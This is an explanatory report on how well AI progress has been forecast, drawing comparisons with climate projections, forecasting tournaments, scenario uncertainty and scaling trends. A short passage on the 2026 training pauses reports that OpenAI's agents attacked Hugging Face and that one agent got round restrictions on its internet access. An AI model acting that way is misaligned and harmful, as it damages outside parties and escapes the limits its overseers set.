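The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting many kinds of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. Participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

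By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to what AI systems then achieved, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
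| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models made all four more likely. The table is therefore better read as showing one large error about the pace of progress than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

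Some superforecasters also seem to have missed recent news. Steinhardt found that in the first stage they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% by 2024, although Minerva had reached 50% around the time they answered. They raised their forecasts in later stages.

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about green technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of CO2 from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The physics behind the successful warming projections does not help predict how quickly companies will build these machines.

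Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture, so the AI results alone are weak evidence that expertise helps. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

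Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison combines all subjects, so it does not show how well a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

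### The survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the following year. The 421 respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. About half of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, because the survey's designers wanted to know whether AI would soon automate that research.

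The table gives Epoch AI's reported results. The skill column compares the median forecast with a forecast of no change from the starting value. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised a score during the survey, the starting value includes that increase. The last column shows how often the result fell inside the range that a respondent had given an 80% chance of containing it.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Skill | Result inside 80% range |
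|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 | 77% |
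| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the 80% ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, so respondents had a good sense of how uncertain they were. (The figure for OSWorld may refer to an earlier result of 66.3%.) AI forecasters did better here than in any of the other contests, but some of that was luck. On FrontierMath, the median of the forecasts made before o3 appeared was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. These errors cancelled out when the forecasts were pooled, giving 40%, which was almost exactly right. Opposite errors also cancelled out in Mitchell's 1970 projection of global warming.

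The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was too high, perhaps because some of the benchmark's tests were faulty. OpenAI later found faulty tests in at least 16% of the problems. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored at most about 84%. The Epoch AI writer doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because different models had collectively solved 87% of the benchmark's problems.

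On Cybench, some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because the scores might draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. Others based their forecasts on the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the trend. The OSWorld forecasts are hard to judge because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

Respondents did worse on questions about the world outside the tests. Part of their error on revenue came from the survey, which gave a starting figure based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024 instead of the right figure for the end of that year, about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the right figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow, and a forecast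 of no change would have been much closer.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same rise for models' ability to act on their own. Both ratings rose. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast. The accuracy of these forecasts depended as much on how OpenAI judged its own models as on what the models could do.

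### Forecasters who grade themselves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over the programming behind AI research and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared the scenario's first months with what happened. It calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, and put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

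| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on choices that the group made after the event. The group averaged across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The group preferred categories because its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, not how much compute there will be. METR's 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's forecasting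 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's published chart, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the chart, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the group told them.

If everything in the scenario unfolds at 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become about 32, so programming is automated in late 2027 and superintelligence follows in mid-2029. Because the group expects growth in compute and in the number of researchers to slow, it moves these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates assume that the 65% pace, measured over less than a year and mostly on compute, business figures and benchmarks, will also hold for the automation of research, which the grading could not test.

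State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that has ended with a list of predictions since 2018, has the longest public record of yearly forecasts. It has graded 69 of its own predictions: 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A July 2026 analysis of the forecasts made up to 2024 gave half marks for partly correct answers. The forecasts scored highest, at 75%, on what companies would build and sell, and scored 38% on both investment and geopolitics. Many of the misses predicted events too early. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training one model within a year, but it took longer.

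The writers choose their own questions and prefer surprising events. They would score higher by predicting that nothing unusual would happen, so their overall score of 57% could reflect considerable skill or very little. It is hard to tell which, because they do not publish a probability for each prediction.

Some forecasts for 2026 already have a provisional score. In January, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, named ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), describes how she reviewed these forecasts in August with help from two AI models.

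| Field | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not done |
| Planning | Organise a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Nearly | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
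| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

Cotra's impression is that AI is reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. The count only weakly supports this. Her probabilities imply that AI should manage about five of her ten tasks by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at an even pace. By then it had clearly managed two, or four at most if judged generously. She also chose tasks that were easy to describe, which she notes tend to be easier for AI than other work.

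According to Planned Obsolescence, in January she had also predicted figures for the end of the year, including a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and combined revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. By early March she already thought the time horizon forecast was too low. It may never be possible to check that forecast properly, because 24 hours is beyond the range METR can measure reliably.

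### From next year's scores to human-level AI

So far there is no sign that people who forecast next year's scores well also have the best estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

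These two groups can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track progress towards it, so an accurate forecast of a benchmark score supports neither of them. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents' median date of 2030 for human-level AI would "naively" be on track too, since they were about right on benchmarks. That follows only if they were also right about how high scores must go before machines can replace people in every task, which the survey did not test.

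Keeping score helps with short-run forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, which identified people and methods that did much better than simple baselines. They consider it an open problem whether this works for questions that take decades to settle.

The next answers from the 2022 tournament are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Another is how much the Earth's surface will have warmed.

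## Scenarios and the sources of uncertainty

A climate projection can go wrong because the climate fluctuates by chance, because the model responds too strongly or too weakly to forcing, or because people emit more or less than assumed. Climate scientists can estimate how much each adds to the uncertainty. The same division helps explain why AI has progressed faster than a well-known 2020 forecast predicted. It works less well for AI, though, because researchers infer one of the main inputs, the improvement in algorithms, from the performance they want to explain.

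### Dividing the uncertainty in a climate projection

The division comes from Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*. They took temperature projections from 15 climate models, each run under a high, a medium and a low emissions scenario, and fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 runs. The fluctuations around the curves gave them the internal variability. Differences between models under the same scenario gave the model uncertainty, and differences between the average results for each scenario gave the scenario uncertainty. They expressed each as a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and added them up:

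total variance = internal variability + model uncertainty + scenario uncertainty

As an invented example, suppose the standard deviations for some future decade are 0.05 °C for internal variability, 0.3 °C for models and 0.2 °C for scenarios. The variances are then 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.04, so models account for 68% of the total and scenarios for 30%. If modellers learned the exact future emissions, the overall standard deviation would fall only from 0.36 to 0.30 °C.

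The balance changes with time. The table gives Hawkins and Sutton's results for regional temperatures, averaged over a decade.

| Years ahead | Largest source of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Internal variability (40% to 60% of the total in most regions) |
| 30 to 40 | Differences between models, almost everywhere |
| 80 to 90 | Emissions scenario over much of the globe, but models at high latitudes |

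Internal variability matters less for the global average temperature than for regional temperatures. The choice of scenario makes very little difference to either for about the first 30 years, because emissions take a long time to have their full effect.

Relative to the expected warming, the uncertainty in global temperature projections is smallest about 40 years ahead, counting from 2000. Most forecasts instead get worse the further ahead they go. Over shorter periods the expected warming is small compared with natural fluctuations and the differences between models, and over longer ones the scenarios diverge.

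Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) refined the method in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*. Fitting a smooth curve can misclassify a slow natural fluctuation as a response to greenhouse gases, so they used seven large ensembles, which separate the two more reliably. They found that the original method could be off by up to 20% for the global average and up to 50% for smaller areas such as the British Isles. They also note that the three sources of uncertainty are not strictly independent, although calculations that allow for this give similar results. For global temperature, the scenario becomes the largest source by about the middle of this century.

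All these figures measure how much projections differ from one another, not how wrong they will be. Models that share a fault, as they seem to in the tropical Pacific, can produce similar projections and still be wrong. The share of uncertainty attributed to scenarios also depends on which scenarios researchers include, since nobody has assigned them probabilities.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

Scenario builders start from a story about population, economic growth, technology and policy, and use economic models to turn it into yearly emissions. Climate modellers need only the emissions or the resulting gas concentrations. Many stories can lead to the same emissions, so a scenario can be a useful input even if its story is wrong.

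The most disputed scenario, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 W/m² of forcing it reaches in 2100. In it, CO2 emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, describes its history. When researchers published the scenario in 2011, global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade. They chose it to represent the high end, around the 90th percentile, of scenarios without new climate policy. Many people nevertheless presented it as "business as usual". In 2017 critics questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it, and in 2020 Hausfather and Peters urged others to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one.

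*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) now calls emissions this high implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have introduced climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly. The researchers had changed their view of future emissions, not of how the climate responds to them, but President Trump took this as an admission that the United Nations' projections had been wrong.

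Roger Pielke Jr, one of the main critics of RCP8.5, argues that the scenario was flawed from the start because it assumed a rapid return to coal. Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly agree. They think the average of the older no-policy scenarios, about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, is a better guide than RCP8.5 to where the world was heading. Current policies point to about 2.8 °C. Measured against that average, policy and technology have cut the expected warming by about 0.7 °C, whereas a comparison with RCP8.5 would give 1.7 °C.

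Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, defends extreme scenarios as experiments, because a large forcing makes the climate's response easier to distinguish from chance. The IPCC also wanted to describe a world 4 °C warmer, and enough models reached that temperature only under SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Pielke accepts such uses, and Schmidt criticises consultants and banks that treat projections as predictions. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much harm the label "business as usual" did. Anyone who planned for RCP8.5 as the most likely future was planning for about 1.7 °C more warming than current policies imply, even with a perfect climate model.

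### What the new scenarios change

The new set has seven scenarios. In the High scenario, governments abandon existing climate policies, in the Medium scenario they keep policies as they were in 2025, and in the others they take stronger action at various dates. Early estimates of warming in 2100 range from about 1.5 to 3.5 °C. The range has also narrowed at the bottom, since none of the new scenarios keeps warming below 1.5 °C throughout the century.

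Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimate about 3.3 °C of warming for the High scenario and 2.8 °C for the Medium one. The Medium scenario alone has a 5% to 95% range of 2.1 to 3.7 °C, because nobody knows exactly how sensitive the climate is or how much CO2 the land and ocean will absorb. That range is about three times as wide as the gap between the two central estimates, so lower emissions do not rule out severe warming.

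A United Nations report also puts warming under current policies at up to 2.8 °C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Pielke, in *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, gets a median of 2.1 °C by keeping only scenarios that fit recent emissions and the International Energy Agency's outlook to 2050. The median rises to 2.7 °C if he uses an outlook in which emissions stay near today's level instead of falling by about 1% a year.

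Van Vuuren and colleagues also want most models to calculate the CO2 concentration from the emissions in each scenario. Earlier rounds supplied the concentration to the models, so the results left out the uncertainty about how much CO2 stays in the air. The change will probably make the models' results differ more.

### The same division for AI

The table shows how the division could apply to AI. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A new method that reaches the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute.

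| Source of uncertainty | Global warming | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Emissions | Spending, chips, electricity, data and policy |
| Response | Warming per unit of forcing | Capability gained per unit of effective compute |
| Noise | El Niño and other fluctuations | Release dates and scoring |

Noise can dominate short-term forecasts of AI, as it does short-term forecasts of regional climate. For example, a day's delay in publishing Minerva's MATH score would have turned the large underestimate of 2022 into an overestimate. A shift of a few months matters much less to a ten-year forecast.

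The scenario, however, matters much sooner for AI than for the climate. CO2 builds up in the air, so past emissions largely determine the warming of the next few decades. AI has less of this inertia. If the compute in the largest training run grows fourfold each year, the largest runs from all earlier years combined used only a third as much as this year's (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3). Forecasters get some notice from data centres under construction, but a change in spending or policy could still affect AI within a few years.

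Nobody can yet say reliably what percentage of the uncertainty in AI forecasts comes from each of the three sources. Hawkins and Sutton could do so for the climate because many groups had run their own models under the same scenarios. AI forecasters would need a similar set of independent models run on shared inputs, and no such project seems to exist.

### Cotra's forecast of 2020

The best test case is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. She estimated how fast effective compute would grow from trends in spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. She then estimated how much compute AGI would need by comparing it with biological anchors, such as the computation a human brain performs and all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She took a weighted average of the anchors and calculated when developers would have that much compute.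 The median date was about 2053.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumptions with later figures from Epoch AI, which combine data for 2020 to 2025 with projections for the next few years. Alexander took the comparison from John Crox's 2025 review of a similar model. The first figure in the table follows from the two below it.

| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's figures |
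|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. She did not account for longer training runs, which explain some of the gap in training compute. Her error on algorithms was large, and it accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in her forecast of effective compute, measured in doublings.

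Small differences in yearly growth also compound. Over five years, Cotra's rates would multiply effective compute by about 600, and Epoch AI's by about 140,000. Even the modest difference in training compute growth would lead to an almost fourfold gap.

Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one bad estimate made the answer wrong. He reports that Crox, who was reviewing a model by Tom Davidson, put Epoch AI's figures into it and got a date of 2030. But Davidson's model also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and it already gave 2043 with the older figures. At Epoch AI's rate, effective compute grows by any given factor in about 46% less time. If both rates stayed constant, this would cut Cotra's 33-year wait to about 18 years, moving her date to 2038. Correcting the inputs would have improved her forecast a great deal, but it may not explain all of the difference between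 2053 and 2030.

Several climate projections superficially resemble Cotra's AGI forecast. Reviewers used measurements of later warming to show that the first IPCC report had the wrong forcing but roughly the right response. Nobody can yet check Cotra's estimate of how much compute AGI needs, because AGI has not arrived. Alexander compares the corrected date with what people in the field now expect, rather than with an outcome.

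The anchors may also have looked better than they were because their errors cancelled out. Alexander points out that removing the highest and lowest anchors, and keeping only the one based on a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. He cannot tell whether this reflects good design or luck.

Critics had identified some of the weaknesses earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, distrusted the whole approach and expected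 a new kind of AI to make it obsolete. Alexander thinks that no such change has happened yet, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates.

### Is better software an input or a response?

Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition systems developed between 2012 and 2019. They stopped training each one when it matched the performance of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, and recorded how much computation it had used. The 2019 system needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet. The table converts this and other estimates into yearly growth.

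| Estimate | Time to halve the computation needed | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| A type of planning problem, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
| Six areas of computing, from an older study | 13 to 36 months | 1.3- to 1.9-fold |
| Cotra's assumption | 32 months | 1.3-fold |
| Epoch AI's figure for leading AI systems | 8 months | 3.0-fold |

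Cotra chose a slower rate than the image study found because she expected progress to be harder on a broad, poorly defined goal than on a fixed test. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. But even the unadjusted figure of 1.7 would have been far too low. According to Alexander, later research showed that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy tasks where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

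Algorithmic progress is hard to treat like radiative forcing because it can't be measured independently of performance. Physicists can calculate the forcing from CO2 without temperature records, but AI researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to reach a given level of performance on a test, and the result depends on which test they use.

The problem is worst when researchers work backwards from finished models. Suppose a new model performs as well as they would expect from 100 times the effective compute of an old one, but its developer used only ten times the training compute. They would conclude that algorithms had become ten times as efficient. If the model had performed only as well as expected from 50 times the effective compute, they would conclude that algorithms had become five times as efficient. Because they attribute to algorithms whatever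 the training compute doesn't explain, they cannot tell from this calculation whether the link between effective compute and capability has changed.

Controlled experiments avoid some of this. Researchers can train an old method and a new one with equal compute, measure the gain on one set of tasks, and use it to predict results on another. This is a real test because the prediction can fail. Cotra informally made this kind of prediction from the image study, and it failed.

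We could class Cotra's mistake as an error about the inputs or about the response, depending on how we count algorithms. If they are an input, her mistake resembles Hansen's assumption of too much methane in Scenario B. If they are part of the response, she misjudged how much developers would get out of each unit of computation, which is closer to an error in a climate model's physics. Climate modellers face a milder version of this choice when they decide whether to give a model emissions or concentrations, because they can at least measure the CO2 in the air without looking at the temperature.

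### Scenarios for AI, and the pauses of 2026

*AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's study of current trends, is the most detailed projection of AI's inputs. It estimates that the total computing power of leading AI chips grows 2.3-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold. In 2025 a single run used about 2.5% of the available chips. If both trends continued and runs did not become longer, one run would need every available chip between 2030 and 2032. The scenario is therefore possible until about 2030, but extending it far into the 2030s requires assuming that chip production speeds up.

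Epoch AI expects the chips for the largest runs of 2030 to cost about $200 billion. It gives three main reasons the trends might break: a change in investors' mood or regulation, a shortage of chips or power, and the automation of AI research. The first two would change the inputs. Automated research could also change how much capability developers get from those inputs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes slower, steady and faster paths for AI capability itself, whereas a climate scenario describes only the inputs, from which models calculate the warming. If AI progress turned out to be slow, a forecaster could not tell from such a path alone whether developers had used less compute or gained less capability from it.

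Events in 2026 showed how quickly the inputs can change. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other tool-use training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

A short pause has a small effect. If compute grows fourfold a year, a two-week pause leaves a developer with about 5% less compute at any later date than it would otherwise have had, and a six-month pause leaves it with half as much. The real effect could be smaller, because data centres can keep expanding while training stops, or larger if other companies pause too.

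The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. That decision changed when outsiders could test the model, but not what it could do. A forecast of public benchmark scores for the end of 2026 could therefore be too high even if its estimate of AI capabilities was right.

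## Whether the underlying law stays the same

The physics of CO2 stays the same over the period a warming projection covers, but AI developers keep changing how they train and run their models. Some climate feedbacks do shift as the world warms, though this has so far made little difference to the pace of warming. Some AI trends have continued through changes of method, but progress sped up around 2024 in a way that the older scaling laws could not have predicted.

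### How the climate's response could change

The simple rule for projecting warming treats the climate's response to forcing as a constant. This works because the change so far is small, and almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short range. The Earth's surface averages about 14 °C, or 287 degrees above absolute zero, so 1.4 °C of warming is an increase of only 0.5%. The extra heat a surface gives off for each further degree depends on the cube of its temperature above absolute zero, which has grown by about 1.5%.

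Feedbacks can change by more than this. The melting of snow and ice, for example, has less effect once little is left to melt. In the feedback formula, if f rose from 0.60 to 0.62, the eventual warming from doubled CO2 would increase from 3.0 to 3.2 °C.

Clouds could cause a larger shift. The cool water of the eastern tropical Pacific helps maintain a layer of low cloud that reflects sunlight. If that water starts to catch up with the warming elsewhere, some of the cloud will probably disappear, and the planet will warm more for each unit of forcing than it has so far. A projection scaled up from past warming would then be too low.

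Thresholds could bring more abrupt changes. As an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster, so beyond some temperature the loss would continue even if warming stopped. Trees in the Amazon return much of the rain to the air, so if enough of them died, the rest of the forest could become too dry to survive. Frozen ground in the Arctic gives off CO2 and methane as it thaws.

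These processes could do great damage, but they have added little to the rate of global warming. Ice sheets take centuries or longer to melt, and they raise the sea level much more than the temperature. Forests and frozen ground also release carbon more slowly than human activity does. If they released 100 billion tonnes of carbon as CO2 by 2100 (an invented figure, deliberately large) and half of it stayed in the air, the CO2 concentration would rise by about 24 ppm. That would add 0.29 W/m² of forcing and 0.14 °C of warming, or about 0.02 °C per decade. Human activity now adds 0.27 °C per decade.

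Falling aerosol pollution can explain at least part of the faster warming of recent years, and it is a change in the climate's inputs rather than in its response to them. That response has stayed nearly constant over 1.4 °C of warming, but this doesn't guarantee that it would over 4 °C.

### From larger models to longer reasoning

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger models to predict more text, which is called pretraining. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Developers can also get better results from a trained model by letting it work for longer or make more attempts.

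Extra attempts help most when a model already succeeds occasionally. If it solves a problem 10% of the time and a program can recognise the right answer, ten attempts raise the chance of success to 65%, and 22 raise it to 90%. If it solves the problem only 0.1% of the time, 22 attempts raise the chance to 2%.

The Chinchilla formula has two inputs, model size and the amount of training text. Neither changes when a model practises mathematics or spends longer on an answer, so a forecaster who used only this formula would have predicted no gain from these new methods. The formula still describes pretraining, but pretraining now accounts for less of what a model can do.

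Much less is public about how the newer methods scale. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy on competition mathematics rising roughly with the logarithm of compute, both during reinforcement learning and when the model answered questions, but gave no compute figures. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. For compute used in answering, they draw on a 2023 study of how developers can trade training compute against longer answers. By their reading, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of a model. They warn that this estimate is out of date and combines two studies with different tasks.

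Forecasters in 2023 had reason to expect gains of this kind, because they knew that more computation at answering time could partly make up for using a smaller model. Wei and colleagues had also found that writing out intermediate steps helped some large models. But forecasters had no published curve from which to predict how much reinforcement learning would add, or when.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do yet. He points to a 2016 magazine table of what AI could and could not do, which omits both programming and mathematics. He suggests forecasters should instead start from something that does not depend on current methods, such as the resources of the human brain.

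In his own estimate, Erdil assumes that finding learning algorithms as good as the brain's will take between the total computation spent so far, at most about 10^30 operations, and 10^45, an upper limit for what evolution could have used. If every tenfold step in between is equally likely to be enough, and developers increase the total a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding such algorithms. Erdil halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then argues that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more compute. The estimate depends on the guess that all the steps are equally likely, rather than on today's methods continuing.

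### How much faster AI progress became

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That puts the earlier pace at about 8 points a year. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore shows one increase in pace among released models, but no clear sign of a second.

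The change came about five months before o1, so reasoning models may not explain all of it, though noisy scores make the exact date uncertain. Epoch AI also looked for acceleration on four separate measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed none. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may not reward what developers have been training for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

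METR's time horizons show a larger change, but the size of the change depends on where the trend starts. METR originally reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The first three rows of the table use its revised estimates from January 2026. The last row uses later estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, all close to four months. The final column starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025 and extends each trend for two years, counting 40 hours as a working week.

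| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1.6 weeks |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 6 weeks |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 36 weeks |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 8-fold | 8 weeks |

Two people using the same organisation's data could therefore disagree by a factor of 22 about the horizon two years later. A late start date reflects current methods better because it excludes years when developers used different ones, but it leaves so few models that one unusually good or bad result can change the slope.

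Some of the apparent acceleration also comes from METR's new set of tasks. In the January figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in 29 months, or one doubling every 4.9 months. The new tasks increased the ratio between the two horizons by a factor of at least 2.4. Without that increase, the doubling time would have been about 6.2 months.

One striking model is not enough to show that the trend has changed again. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd asked whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had departed from the faster trend that began in 2024. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

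### Whether the faster trend can last

A steady trend can come from a series of methods that each eventually stop producing gains. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by ten before its gains level off, and developers find a new one every two years. The horizon will grow about threefold a year for as long as developers keep finding new methods. A forecaster could predict this growth by extending the long-term trend, without knowing what the next method would be, but would wrongly predict a plateau if they studied only one method.

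Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, makes a similar argument. It treats substantial advances as already part of the trend, and estimates that advances large enough to break the trend in automating software engineering occur about once a decade. From METR's data, it projected a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, so the projection was, if anything, too slow. This is one piece of evidence that progress will not fall below the trend, although METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours.

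The argument for a slowdown is that the inputs to AI progress are limited. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He argues that reinforcement learning uses compute much less efficiently than pretraining. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before getting feedback on whether its answer was right.

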